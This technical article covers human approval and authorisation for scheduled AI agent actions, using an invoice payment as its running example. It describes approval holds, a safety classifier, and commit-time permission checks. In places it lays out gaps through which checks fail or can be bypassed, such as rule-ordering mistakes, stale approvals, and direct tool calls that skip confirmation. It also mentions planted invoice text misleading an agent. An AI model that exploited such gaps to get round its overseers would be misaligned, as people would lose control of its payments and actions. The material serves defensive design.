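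Several designs stop unattended runs from scheduling anything. In Squirro, a scheduled run cannot create or reschedule a task. PraisonAI takes scheduling tools away from unattended agents by default, and Claude Code's `/schedule` command does not work inside a cloud session. Under these limits, if the payment system is down at 02:00, the agent cannot schedule another attempt for 06:00, so the user has to include retries in the original permission or accept that a person will deal with the failure. The restriction still seems worthwhile, because a task that can create other tasks can continue through them past any end date its owner set.

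### Payments signed in advance

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is the most detailed published design here for approving a payment before it exists. Its standardisation now continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys. AP2 has a mode for buyers who are absent, for requests such as buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. It works through "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what the buyer allowed. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the steps:

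1. The agent tells the buyer what it understands the task to be and drafts the limits. A screen that runs on ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows the limits to the buyer, who confirms them with a fingerprint or similar check.
2. That software signs two "open" mandates, one for what the agent may buy and one for how it may pay. Both contain the agent's public key, so that another program cannot use them.
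3. The buyer leaves. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, the merchant signs the final order, and the agent signs "closed" mandates for that order alone.
4. The provider of the buyer's card or wallet checks the payment against the signed limits before it releases the means to pay. The merchant checks the order.

Older descriptions, such as PayPal's, call the buyer's advance permission an "intent mandate". The buyer approves a class of purchases, and the other parties later receive the details of one exact purchase with proof that it belongs to that class. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* (AP2) assumes that nobody can reliably prevent planted instructions from misleading an agent, so it requires ordinary code to check the purchase against the buyer's limits. If a checker meets a limit it does not recognise, it must treat the limit as broken. The merchant can also ask the buyer to return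 and approve the final order personally.

A buyer can sign an AP2 *Payment Mandate* that limits a payment to a range of amounts, a list of payees, a list of cards or accounts, and a window of dates. For repeated payments, the buyer can add a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. The mandate can also have its own expiry time, and AP2 recommends the shortest one that still lets the agent finish. AP2's sample mandate expires one hour after it is created. The mandate for the invoice would have to last from Monday to Friday, and most of the changes in the previous section could happen in that time. A date window that opens on Friday would at least stop the agent from paying early.

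If the authorisation limits only the payee and amount, the agent could pay any of this supplier's bills up to 4,000 euros. AP2 can tie the payment to the mandate for the order, which lists acceptable items by identifier and quantity. If the company used the invoice number as the identifier, a corrected invoice with the same number would still match. To prevent that, the company would have to record a fingerprint of the invoice file, a short code computed from its contents that changes whenever the file does.

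AP2 also relies on the agent's own software to prevent double payment. This software must not sign a second purchase under the same mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. Card networks and payment processors may refuse overlapping purchases, but the protocol does not require them to. A retry after a lost connection could easily pay a supplier's invoice twice, so the company's payment system should keep its own count of payments.

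AP2 is also an imperfect fit because it assumes a shop that signs an order, and its first version focused on cards, with real-time bank transfers planned for later. A company that pays its suppliers by bank transfer could still use AP2's list of limits without adopting the protocol.

### The permission for the invoice

The user's permission on Monday could then look like this:

| Term | What the user allows | What this excludes |
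|---|---|---|
| Account | The user's own, for as long as they may make payments | A run that continues after they leave finance |
| Supplier | This supplier, at the bank details on Monday's invoice | A payment to a new bank account |
| Invoice | This number and this version of the file | Other invoices, and a corrected copy |
| Amount | At most 4,000 euros, in one payment | A higher sum, or a second payment after an error |
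| Time | Friday from 02:00, void after 18:00 | A payment by a run that started in time but finished late |
| Tools | Reading the invoice and making the payment | Sending email, creating or changing tasks |

An "at most" limit lets the agent take a discount for early payment, but it also lets the agent pay only one euro. AP2's range has an optional minimum to prevent this. The user could also list which changes to the agent leave the permission valid, as Zhang and Zhang propose.

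Even plain terms can be entered incorrectly in software. Claude Code interprets a bare cron expression as UTC in cloud tasks and as local time in desktop tasks. The dates in AP2's examples are in UTC. In Berlin in summer, 18:00 is 16:00 UTC, so copying "18:00" into a field that expects UTC would extend the permission by two hours. AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents, so the limit should be entered as 400000, although AP2's short example uses 100.50. It gives no unit for the total budget, which is 1000.00 in the example. If one program wrote 400000 there in cents and another read it in euros, the budget would be a hundred times too high.

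The permission also doesn't include the company's own limit, because the invoice was below it on Monday. After Wednesday's change, the payment is still within what the user allowed but above what the company lets an agent pay on its own. Software that checks only the user's permission on Friday will make the payment.

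## Holding a run until a person approves

The payment software therefore has to check the company's limit as well as the user's permission. At 02:03 on Friday the agent requests a payment of 4,000 euros. The limit is now 3,000 euros, so a person has to approve the payment, but everyone who could is asleep. The software can hold the run, which means stopping it, saving its state and resuming it only after a person answers.

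### From the request to the answer

Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* is a sample program from a company whose software keeps long-running jobs going through crashes and restarts. In the sample, an agent wants to delete test data from a production database and waits for permission. Applied to the invoice, the steps are:

1. The model proposes a call to the payment tool and fills in the supplier's account, the sum and the date.
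2. The software checks the call against its rules and finds that it needs a person's approval.
3. The software saves the run's state, including the proposed call and an identifier for this request.
4. The software notifies the approver. The sample only prints a message on the developer's screen, but a real system might send an email or a Slack message.
5. The approver's answer reaches the run as a "signal", a message from a program outside it. The signal contains the identifier, the decision and a reason.
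6. If the approver agrees, the run resumes and makes the payment. If the approver refuses or the time limit passes, the run cancels the payment.

According to Temporal, a run can wait at step 5 for hours or days without using any computing resources. Its state stays in storage until a signal delivers the answer or a "durable timer", which enforces the time limit, runs out. The timer also survives disruptions, so a noon deadline still applies if the server crashes at 04:00.

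The sample's default time limit is five minutes, and Hermes Agent, made by Nous Research, gives its user the same time to answer. That is reasonable for someone at a keyboard, but scheduled runs need a longer limit because a request sent at 02:03 would lapse at 02:08, when the user is probably asleep.

Developers should also test that a hold works, because a small mistake can remove it. In the code in Temporal's guide, the run waits until `approval_decision` is no longer empty. But the function that receives the signal has the same name, so in Python the name is never empty and the wait would end immediately. A developer who copied this code might not notice until they left a request unanswered and the run continued anyway.

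The identifier ties each answer to one request. ProjectDiscovery's *Approve or decline a suspended tool call*, from the security company's manual for its agent, describes a safeguard against double approval. The system moves a held run from "suspended" to "resuming" in one indivisible step, so the run resumes only once even if two managers click "approve" at the same moment.

Declining a request does not always end the run. If someone declines a plan in ProjectDiscovery's system, the agent writes a revised plan, which also needs approval. Cancelling the task takes a separate command. An approver who declines the invoice payment because the company is in dispute with the supplier probably wants the run to end, so the approval screen should also include an option to cancel it.

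The approver also needs enough information to decide. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that the request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the run's history. For the invoice, the request should also give the reason for the hold, because an approver who does not know that the limit changed on Wednesday may wonder why they are being asked to approve a routine payment.

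Finally, the request has to reach someone with the authority to answer it. According to Squirro's *API Reference*, users can see and act on only their own scheduled tasks, and even a project's administrator can't access other people's. That is fine for a nightly summary, but the request to approve the invoice would presumably go back to the user who scheduled the payment, who may have no authority to approve anything above the limit.

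### The whole run or one call

A company could instead hold the entire run at 02:00, before the agent does anything. Squirro's *CLI Reference* describes a similar setup. Each task and its schedule have separate switches, and if only the schedule is off, someone can still start the task by hand. But the platform then lists the task as paused, with no next run, so the user needs their own reminder that the invoice is due.

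Holding the whole run guarantees that the agent does nothing until a person approves, and the agent then starts with current information. But the approver sees little more than the user saw on Monday. Every run waits, even one that would have found nothing to pay. The approver may also have to answer twice, because after the first approval the agent would still read the invoice and propose a payment above the limit.

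If the software holds only the payment call, the agent can read the invoice overnight and the approver sees the exact payment in the morning. This seems better for the invoice, since reading it changes nothing, but it works less well when the agent takes other actions first. If the agent emails the supplier at 02:02 to say that the money is on its way, the email has already gone out when the approver refuses the payment at 08:30. The invoice permission avoids this by excluding email. If a task needs both tools, the software should hold the email as well, or let the agent send it only after the payment.

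### Choosing which calls wait

Squirro lets a project's developers give each tool on an external server one of four "dispositions":

- `approve` lets the call run without asking anyone.
- `interactive` pauses the run and asks the person in the conversation.
- `defer` holds the run until someone approves the call later.
- `reject` refuses the call, and the agent has to plan around the refusal.

The default is `interactive`. Nobody is in the conversation during a scheduled run, so the platform holds an `interactive` call until someone approves it, unless the task is configured otherwise. If a developer connects a payment server and forgets to write any rules, the platform will hold scheduled payments for approval.

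The task's owner can add `allow`, `ask` and `block` rules. If the server and the task disagree about a tool, the stricter setting wins. `approve` and `allow` are the mildest settings, and `reject` and `block` are the strictest. In between, `defer` is stricter than `interactive` and `ask`. For an invented payment server, the rules could work out like this:

| Tool | Server's setting | Task's rule | What happens at 02:00 |
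|---|---|---|---|
| `read_invoice` | `approve` | None | The call runs |
| `pay_invoice` | `approve` | `ask` | The run waits for a person |
| `add_payee` | `reject` | `allow` | The platform refuses the call |
| `list_accounts` | None | None | The run waits, because the default is `interactive` |

The last row shows a drawback of the cautious default. Listing the company's accounts is harmless, but no rule covers it, so the run could stop there before it proposes the payment. The approver would then approve the listing at 08:30 and get a second request for the payment.

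When one of the server's rules conflicts with one of the task's rules, the stricter rule applies. Within either list, the last matching rule applies, even if it is less strict. If a developer writes a rule that rejects `pay_invoice` and then a rule that approves every tool beginning with `pay_`, the payment goes through. If the rules are in the opposite order, the platform refuses the payment.

Owners can also have a task refuse calls that would otherwise wait. Squirro saves this setting together with the task's rules, and a new entry replaces all of them. If the user enters only this setting to make the task stricter, the `ask` rule for `pay_invoice` disappears, the server's `approve` applies, and the payment goes through without a person's approval.

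These rules match tool names, so they cannot hold only payments above 3,000 euros. The company could instead offer two payment tools, one that its server caps at the current limit and one without a cap, and hold only calls to the second. On Wednesday it would then need to lower the cap in only one place.

Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes a simpler choice for the Azure SRE Agent. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to cloud infrastructure, such as restarting a service, and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. New agents start in Review mode, but new scheduled tasks start in Autonomous mode. Someone used to approving the agent's changes in chat could therefore schedule the same work and never be asked to approve it. Switching the agent back to Review does not affect a task that has its own mode setting.

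Review mode also lets emails and Teams messages go ahead unless the company adds separate rules for those tools, so the agent could announce a restart by email while the restart itself waits for approval. Even in autonomous mode, a run may not finish unattended. Microsoft says the agent requests temporary access on a user's behalf if it lacks a permission it needs.

Microsoft recommends starting in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the kinds of action the user always approves. A daily task gives the user 14 to 28 runs to judge from in that time, but a monthly task gives about one, so counting runs would make more sense than counting weeks for infrequent tasks.

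### A classifier in place of prompts

In April 2026, Claude Code's scheduled cloud runs had "no approval prompts during a run", according to Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, so only the limits the user had set beforehand restricted them. By November, according to Anthropic, new cloud runs normally began in auto mode, which uses the classifier, and some prompts could wait for a person.

The same shift took place in sessions where a person is present. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the change in August for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans because, it says, users do not want constant interruptions. On a scheduled run there is nobody to interrupt, so the benefit is that the run can continue without waiting for an answer.

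Anthropic's auto mode first applies the user's and organisation's rules. An `ask` rule prompts a person and waits for an answer. Read-only actions and most file edits in the working folder then go ahead, and a classifier reviews nearly everything else. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as deploying to production, deleting files in bulk from cloud storage and granting access rights. It also blocks actions that go beyond what the user requested.

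The classifier would probably allow the 4,000-euro payment. Anthropic does not list payments among the actions blocked by default, the user asked for this one, and the classifier does not have the company's limit unless someone supplies it. Claude Code also leaves out the results of the agent's tool calls when it sends an action to the classifier. This prevents text planted in an invoice from manipulating the classifier directly, but the classifier then cannot compare the payment's bank details with those on the invoice.

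To make sure a person sees the payment, the company would need an `ask` rule for the payment tool. A sentence in the prompt, such as "ask me before paying more than 3,000 euros", is less reliable. The classifier treats limits stated in a conversation as a reason to block an action, but it rereads them from the conversation each time, so they can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

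A block from the classifier also differs from a hold, because the agent receives a reason for the block and can try something else. Claude Code prompts a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, so the agent may have tried several approaches before anyone hears of a problem. A run started from a script may have no way to show a prompt, in which case the blocked action does not happen and the agent keeps working.

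Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the classifier may allow some risky actions, for example when the user's intent is unclear, and may block some harmless ones. Anthropic advises against replacing review with auto mode for sensitive operations, which would seem to include paying suppliers.

Codex can similarly replace prompts by sending approval requests to a separate reviewer agent, which decides whether each action should run and gives its reasons. But OpenAI notes that this works only if Codex is making approval requests, and scheduled tasks normally turn them off. Neither a person nor the reviewer then checks a scheduled run, and only the sandbox limits it. An administrator who wants the reviewer to check scheduled runs has to forbid the setting that turns requests off. According to OpenAI, scheduled tasks then follow the approval behaviour of the user's selected mode.

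### When nobody answers

A system that can hold a run also needs to know what to do if no answer comes. The best choice depends mainly on what a delay would cost and how easily someone could undo the action:

| If nobody answers | Cost of delay | Undoing the action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Low for some hours | Hard | A payment due by the end of the day |
| Refuse the call and carry on | Low, and the rest of the run is still useful | Hard | Deleting old files during a nightly check |
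| Skip to the next run | Low, because the next run covers the same work | Easy or hard | A daily summary for customers |
| Escalate to another person | High | Hard | Replacing a faulty program that customers are using |
| Proceed and report | High | Easy | Restarting a test server that people need in the morning |

Snowflake's *Permission modes* recommends keeping approval prompts on for overnight tasks, since a stalled task is "safer than auto-approving a runaway agent". jld, a Google forum user, complained in *Scheduled Tasks waiting on approvals... in the middle of the night!* about waking up to find that Antigravity, Google's coding agent, had been waiting for approval to use some tools. The user could find no way to approve a group of tools in advance and did not see the point of scheduled tasks. The complaint is fair if the tools only read data. Standing permission for harmless tools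 would let most of the work continue, and the run could still wait for approval before doing anything hard to undo.

Some products have a separate setting for runs with nobody present. Nous Research lets users choose whether a scheduled job refuses or approves a dangerous command. When OpenClaw cannot reach anyone, its `askFallback` setting determines whether it refuses the command, allows it only if it is already on the allowlist, or allows it regardless.

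Refusing the call lets the agent finish the rest of its work, but the user may not notice that the refused action is missing. In Claude Code's run history, "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported failure. Anthropic tells users to open the run and read its transcript to check whether the agent completed the work. If the software refused the invoice payment at 02:03, the history could show a successful run on Friday morning while the supplier remained unpaid.

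Skipping a run works only if another run will pick up the work. The invoice task has no other run, so skipping it would leave the invoice unpaid. A system can also treat missing information and missing approval differently. According to CloudRadial's *Handling Action Required items in the Inbox*, its unattended workflow steps wait for approval, but they finish instead of stopping to ask a person for information.

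AWS recommends a time limit on approval requests, after which the system passes the request to a second reviewer or falls back on a safe default. The second reviewer must be reachable and have the authority to decide. Waking that person at 02:10 would be excessive for a payment due by 18:00, but reasonable if customers cannot use the company's service.

AWS also has a category for medium-risk actions, which proceed while the system notifies an operator. This could work for restarting a test server. For the invoice, it would defeat the purpose of the lower limit, because any payment above 3,000 euros would go through unless somebody stopped it.

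### When held runs pile up

A recurring task can produce approval requests faster than people answer them. Claude Code's cloud tasks can run every hour, and each run normally opens a new session. If an hourly task reaches an `ask` rule on every run from 18:00 on Friday, 63 prompts could accumulate in 63 separate sessions by 08:30 on Monday.

Squirro's sample run history shows two scheduled runs starting and finishing while an earlier run is still open, so an open run does not appear to stop later ones. Users cannot delete a task until all its runs have ended.

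Duplicate requests are more dangerous than a long list. Suppose a weekly payment run finds an unpaid invoice on Friday and waits for approval. Nobody answers, so the next Friday's run finds the same invoice and requests the same payment. An approver who approves both requests could pay the supplier twice. Matching each answer to its request would not prevent this, because both answers would be valid. The payment system should check whether a payment for that invoice is already waiting before creating another request.

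Claude Code's desktop app avoids some of this by skipping a run if the previous one is still in progress. Anthropic does not specify whether a run waiting at a prompt counts as in progress, but it probably does. In that case, a daily task would leave one unanswered prompt after a week instead of seven. That is safer for payments, but a daily security check would do nothing all week because nobody answered a prompt on the first day. AWS recommends monitoring the number of pending approvals, which would reveal a growing queue. For the desktop app, the age of the oldest request would be more useful to monitor.

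### 08:30

For the invoice, waiting is the best choice at first. The payment is hard to undo, the supplier needs it on Friday but not early that morning, and the user's permission lasts until 18:00. The company could have the software notify a finance manager at 02:03, pass the request to a deputy at 11:00 if the manager hasn't answered, and cancel it at 18:00 if neither has approved it.

The manager opens the request at 08:30. It contains the payee, the account, the sum, a copy of the invoice and a note that the payment exceeds Wednesday's new limit. The manager approves it, and the run resumes after a pause of nearly six and a half hours. But the payment order still contains the details the agent found at 02:03, so the software has to check them again before it releases the money.

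## Re-checking permission when the action takes effect

The agent read version 7 of the supplier's bank record at 02:03 on Friday. At 07:00 a colleague in purchasing entered a new account number, which created version 8. The software had already saved the approval request, so at 08:30 the manager's screen still showed version 7, and the manager approved a payment to the old account.

A check at fire time could not have prevented this, because at 02:00 the bank record had not changed and the agent had not yet proposed a payment. The check is still useful, because it can stop the run before the agent reads any invoices if, for example, the user left finance on Wednesday. But it covers only changes made before the run starts, and this run then waited for almost six and a half hours. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* lists "months or years" as the typical wait for approval in its workflows.

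Checking again when the manager clicks "approve" would catch the new account number but miss any later changes. If the company releases its payments in a batch at noon, there are another three and a half hours in which something could change. The software therefore needs to re-check at the commit, even if it has checked before.

### Rights that can lapse during use

The idea of re-checking permission is older than AI agents. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu pointed out that classic access control checks a right only once, before access begins. They proposed a broader model, usage control, in which a system can also check "ongoing" authorisations, continuously or at intervals, for as long as the use lasts. If the owner revokes the right, the next check ends the use. They noted that systems rarely made ongoing checks at the time.

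In usage control, the system determines whether a right exists when somebody tries to use it, rather than looking up a right stored in a table. It checks the attributes of the user and the object, obligations the user must meet, and conditions such as the time of day. Using a right can change the attributes, as when a purchase reduces a prepaid balance. On this view, the payment software has to establish on Friday whether the user has a right to pay the invoice, because the user did not acquire that right on Monday.

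Many of Park and Sandhu's examples involve music and e-books, where a system can cut off the use halfway through, which isn't possible with a payment. If something changes just before the commit, only the last check can catch it, however often the software checked earlier.

### An approval changes the state, and the rules run again

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer between agents and their tools that applies the same idea to approvals. Every proposed action goes through one function, Eval(A, P, S), where A is the action, P is the policy and S is the system state, including budgets, rate limits and approvals. The function returns PERMIT, DEFER or DENY. Only PERMIT lets the action execute, and DEFER holds it for a person or some other signal.

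When a person approves a held action, the approval does not release it. The system adds the approval to S and runs Eval again. For the invoice, this would work as follows:

1. At 02:03, A is a payment of 4,000 euros, P contains the 3,000-euro limit, and S contains no approval from a manager. Eval returns DEFER.
2. At 08:30, the manager approves, and the software records this in S.
3. Eval runs again with the policy and state at that moment. It returns PERMIT if the approval was the only thing missing. If the company has suspended payments to this supplier overnight, it returns DENY.

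Otherwise, an action could reach the payment system through the policy or through the "approve" button, and the button would bypass every rule changed since the request. Fatmi's rule lets an approver satisfy a condition in the policy but not override the rest of it.

The new evaluation does not involve the language model. Faramesh converts each proposed action into a standard form, so different wordings of the same request give the same record, and it stores that record while the action waits. The agent therefore cannot pick a different payee between the approval and the payment. The new evaluation also will not detect that a corrected invoice has arrived, unless the policy requires the software to check for one.

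A permit can have a time window, after which Eval must run again, and an operator can revoke the permit before it is used. If the system cannot reach a decision because of a crash or a missing policy, it denies the action. In Fatmi's tests on a single workstation, all 50,000 attempts to use permits issued under an outdated policy failed. The median decision time was 2.24 milliseconds, and the 95th percentile was 9.61 milliseconds.

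Fatmi reports 99.93% coverage for normal operation, where coverage is the share of attempts that did not execute without a valid permit. Taken literally, this means about seven attempts in 10,000 executed without a valid permit, which the design is supposed to make impossible. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test software introduced deliberately, so the gap may include requests that never executed.

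Faramesh would stop the payment to the old account only if S included the supplier's bank record and P had a rule about it. Fatmi leaves the policy's content to the company, so the company still has to decide which facts to check.

### Five kinds of evidence

Santos-Grueiro proposes a more specific rule, called commit-time authorization. At the commit, the system must have at least one complete and current justification for the exact effect it is about to make. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence:

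| Evidence | Question at the commit | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Does a permission for this exact effect still stand? | The manager has not withdrawn the approval |
| Premise | Are the facts behind the permission still true? | The bank record is still at version 7, and the invoice file is unchanged |
| Dependency | Has everything that had to happen first happened? | The warehouse has confirmed the delivery |
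| Binding | Does the request match what the person permitted? | The order has the approved payee, account and sum |
| Eligibility | May this run still act? | Nobody has cancelled the task |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The company decides whether to require the other three, and it can add requirements, such as a manager's approval on top of the user's own permission.

The binding covers what the request states, while the premises cover outside facts the decision relied on. If someone edits the account number in the payment order, the binding fails. If the edit is in the supplier's record instead, only the premise fails, because the order still matches what the manager approved.

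The evidence usually comes from different systems. An approval system can confirm the grant, the supplier database can confirm the bank record, and the scheduler can confirm whether the task is still active. Each signs its own claims. The agent may pass along a reference to a justification, but it cannot create or alter the claims, so a misled agent cannot pass the check by making false ones.

In symbols, let *c* be the exact effect, identified by an ID, a target, an operation and a fingerprint of its contents. Let *J* = (*g*, *p*, *d*, *b*, *e*) be a justification made up of a grant, premises, dependencies, a binding and eligibility. With slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

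Valid(*J*) = Shape(*J*) ∧ Trusted(*J*) ∧ Coherent(*J*) ∧ Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(*p*) ∧ Ready(*d*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*)

The sign ∧ means "and", so the justification is invalid if any term fails. Shape requires every necessary piece of evidence to appear exactly once. Trusted requires each piece to come from a source entitled to vouch for it. Coherent requires all the pieces to refer to the same justification. The other five terms correspond to the questions in the table, and the system evaluates them from its records at the commit.

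The effect may go ahead if at least one of the justifications available for it is valid, even if others are outdated. For example, if a manager approves a payment and then withdraws that approval, but a deputy has separately approved the same payment, the software can pay on the deputy's approval.

Standing permissions fit this scheme if the software has recorded their limits properly, because the system that issued the permission has to derive a grant for each exact effect from those limits. It could derive a grant to pay this supplier 4,000 euros from the terms the user set on Monday, but not from "may use the payment tool".

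### Two invalid approvals that look like a valid one

Without the Coherent requirement, a system can assemble an approval that nobody gave. In Santos-Grueiro's example, someone gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket while the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 remains in force.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
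|---|---|---|
| Ticket version it was given for | 7 | 8 |
| Still in force | Yes | No |
| Matches the current ticket | No | Yes |

Neither approval covers the change now, but a program would still apply it if it checked separately for an approval in force and for evidence from an approval of the current version. Approval 3 satisfies one check and approval 4 satisfies the other, and both pieces of evidence are genuine and current.

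A payment system could easily make this mistake. Suppose the manager approves the payment with bank record version 7, and the deputy later approves it with version 8 but withdraws that approval after phoning the supplier. If the software stores "approved: yes" in one place and "last version reviewed: 8" in another, it could pay the new account based on the manager's approval of the old one.

Commit-time authorization requires all the evidence to come from a single justification, so it rejects an approval that mixes evidence from more than one. When Santos-Grueiro removed the coherence test from the checking software, a mixed approval got through, and restoring the test stopped it. This problem appears only in cases built for the study, and none of the 17 security advisories involves it, but guarding against it takes little work. Adding signed justification names took 88 lines of code across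 the test systems, and a company that runs its own approval system could store the approved version inside each approval.

### Making the check and the write one step

Even a complete check can become outdated in the fraction of a second before the software acts on it.

To close that gap, the check and the write have to be atomic, meaning they happen as one indivisible step. If the approvals and the supplier records are in one database, the payment software can lock the relevant entries, check them, mark the order as released and unlock them. A colleague who tries to change the account number in the meantime has to wait. Santos-Grueiro therefore treats any earlier check as provisional. An earlier check can save work by rejecting requests that are bound to fail, but the service that makes the change has to decide again during the write.

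*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) similarly requires the system to verify a permit, use it up and make the irreversible change in one transaction. Alternatively, the recipient can redeem the permit in one step and then apply an effect that is safe to repeat.

The alternative matters for payments because a company's database transaction cannot include a transfer at a bank. The company can make the check atomic with the last step it controls, such as marking the order as released, and then send the order. If the connection fails, the company may have to send the order again, so the bank needs to recognise the duplicate and pay only once.

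Approvals and supplier records may also belong to separate services that cannot lock each other's data. For that case, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation for one exact effect, and the supplier-record service uses up the reservation as it writes.

### What the checks stopped

Santos-Grueiro built a checking program called CommitGate and tested it on three small systems, which handled a web page, a ticket and a branch of work shared between agents. Each system went through eight cases under each of four defences, for a total of 96 executions. Half of the cases were authorised, including some with harmless changes. In the other half, the permission became invalid before the check or just after it, or the evidence was forged or incomplete.

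All four defences let through the 12 authorised effects. With no protection, all 12 unauthorised effects also went through. Re-checking the target shortly before the write let through nine of them, including all three in which the permission changed after the check. A full check inside the write stopped all 12, with or without CommitGate before it.

CommitGate was therefore no safer than a service that performed the whole check itself. Its practical advantages are that it can report which piece of evidence is missing and that different services can share it. A company that writes its own payment software could get the same protection by building the whole check into that software.

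Another test put the approvals and the tickets in separate services. The ticket stayed at version 7 throughout, and only the approval changed. The results for the unauthorised cases were:

| Defence | Approval lost before the last check | Approval lost after the last check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change applied | Change applied |
| Check of the ticket's version during the write | Change applied | Change applied |
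| Re-check of both services by the client | Change refused | Change applied |
| Re-check of both services at a staging step | Change refused | Change applied |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Change refused | Change refused |

The version check is atomic, but it cannot detect a withdrawn approval. The two re-checks test the right facts, but those facts could change between the check and the write. Every defence allowed the authorised changes.

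The panel had 300 runs, 15 for each combination of case and defence. The 15 runs in each combination always had the same outcome. This was to be expected, even though five language models prepared the requests, because each request was fixed before the approval changed and the outcome depended only on the case and the defence.

The LangChain test is closer to the manager's situation. LangChain displays the facts when the model requests a change, accepts the person's answer later, and then executes the change without re-checking them. Santos-Grueiro altered the approval or the ticket during the wait. Across 23 runs that reached this point, LangChain applied all 28 changes that no longer had valid permission. In the matching protected runs, an added check blocked all 28. The model had no turn between the alteration and the execution, so no model could have prevented the error.

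These cases were designed to fail, so the 28 out of 28 result doesn't estimate how often approvals go stale in ordinary use. The cases do show that the gap exists in unmodified LangChain and that a developer can close it without changing LangChain's own code. The added check took 187 lines of code and used one of LangChain's documented extension points. The ticket service also checked again as part of its own write.

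The protection also refused some changes that a person would probably have allowed. In a larger set of LangChain runs, it applied all 62 changes with a current, exact approval and refused the other 69. Sixteen of the refusals came after a change to a field the agent had never read, because the policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket. In a separate test, checks limited to the facts relevant to the effect allowed all nine harmless cases, while counters covering the whole service blocked them. Both kinds of check stopped every unauthorised change. Zheng and colleagues also found that broad version checks stop harmless work.

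### What agent frameworks check when a run resumes

Most companies will build their agents with an existing framework, so it matters what the framework does after somebody clicks "approve".

By default, LangChain matches a person's answers to the waiting actions by their order in a list. For new agents, LangChain recommends a newer mode that gives each action its own identifier. The documentation does not describe a check in either mode for whether the approval or the outside facts still hold.

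LangChain does re-run one rule. According to its *Human-in-the-loop*, a developer can add a `when` condition that decides whether an action needs approval, and the software evaluates it again on resuming. If approval is no longer needed, the action executes and the person's decision has no effect, even if the person rejected it. For example, the condition might compare the payment with the company's current limit. If someone raises the limit back to 5,000 euros at 08:00 and the manager rejects the payment at 08:30, it goes through anyway. LangChain tells developers that the condition must always give the same result for the same action, which rules out a limit that can change during the wait.

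In the newer mode, if someone submits several answers together and one is invalid, the actions with valid answers can execute while still appearing to wait. Answering them again executes them a second time. With a batch of supplier payments, a company could pay some invoices twice.

OpenHands is an open-source agent for software work. The sample code in OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* shows the user all the waiting actions, asks one yes-or-no question, and runs the actions if the user agrees. Santos-Grueiro found that version 1.47.0 of the OpenHands toolkit runs every waiting action after confirmation without rereading the approval policy or outside state. A program can also skip confirmation by calling a tool directly with `execute_tool()`.

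**The OpenAI Agents SDK**, a toolkit for building agents, checks somewhat more. According to Santos-Grueiro, version 0.23.1 looks up the person's decision just before the tool runs, using the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. The fingerprint would no longer match if the account number in the payment order changed after the approval, but a change only in the supplier database would not affect the fingerprint, so the payment would proceed.

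Both language editions of the toolkit can save a held run and resume it later. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* for Python advises developers who expect long waits to save a version number with the run, so that it resumes with the matching code after a change of model, prompt or tools. This prevents crashes, but if the 5,000-euro limit is part of the tool's code, a run saved under the old version would resume with the old limit. The limit should be stored outside the code, where the tool looks it up each time.

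In OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* for JavaScript, a person can approve a tool for the rest of the run, and that approval still applies after the run is saved and reloaded. A manager who picks this option at 08:30 has approved any later payment in the same run, including ones the agent has not proposed yet.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the effect, because checks attached to the agent as a whole do not cover every tool call. For cybersecurity work, it says the system should compare the target, the action, the caller's identity and the permitted time window with the approved scope before the tool runs. The same check would suit payments, but the developer has to write it.

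Dedicated authorisation systems differ too. Santos-Grueiro ran CONTINUITY, another 2026 design, which checks for withdrawn approvals at the last moment. It still applied a permit given for version 7 of a ticket after the ticket had moved to version 8. If it handled payments the same way, it would pay the supplier's old account.

### What the check costs and what the proofs assume

The check takes too little time to justify skipping it. Compared with a simpler program that received the same evidence, CommitGate added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the initial decision and, on average, less than a millisecond to the complete process, which took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. The simpler program also checked the permission during the write, so these figures measure the extra time CommitGate takes over another way of checking. Even the time for the complete process is negligible for a payment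 that has waited since 02:03.

Santos-Grueiro also proved, in the proof-checking language Lean, that every effect the model system commits has a complete and valid justification at that instant. The proof depends on conditions that a real company would have to meet:

- Every protected effect goes through the checking service. An employee or agent with direct access to the bank's website can bypass it.
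- The check and the write really are one step.
- The policy names every fact that matters.
- The services that supply evidence are honest and never reuse an identifier. Reuse can make a mixture of two approvals look like one.
- Version numbers never go backwards. If the company restores its supplier database from a backup, "version 7" could return with different contents.

Tests confirmed that the initial check depends heavily on accurate evidence. When Santos-Grueiro caused the component that looks up current facts to report false ones, the check passed in all three systems.

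The proofs do not cover crashes, so if the payment software sends an order and crashes before recording it, they do not rule out a second payment after the restart. They also do not cover changes to the policy itself or show that the Python programs in the experiments match the mathematical model. Nor do they address whether a payment is a good idea, so an approved payment to a fraudulent supplier could still have a valid justification.

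### 08:31

The company's payment software runs the full check a minute after the manager's approval. The approval is still in force, and the order contains exactly what the manager saw. The invoice file has not changed, nobody has cancelled the task, and it is well before 18:00. But the only justification relies on version 7 of the bank record, which is now at version 8, so the software refuses the payment.

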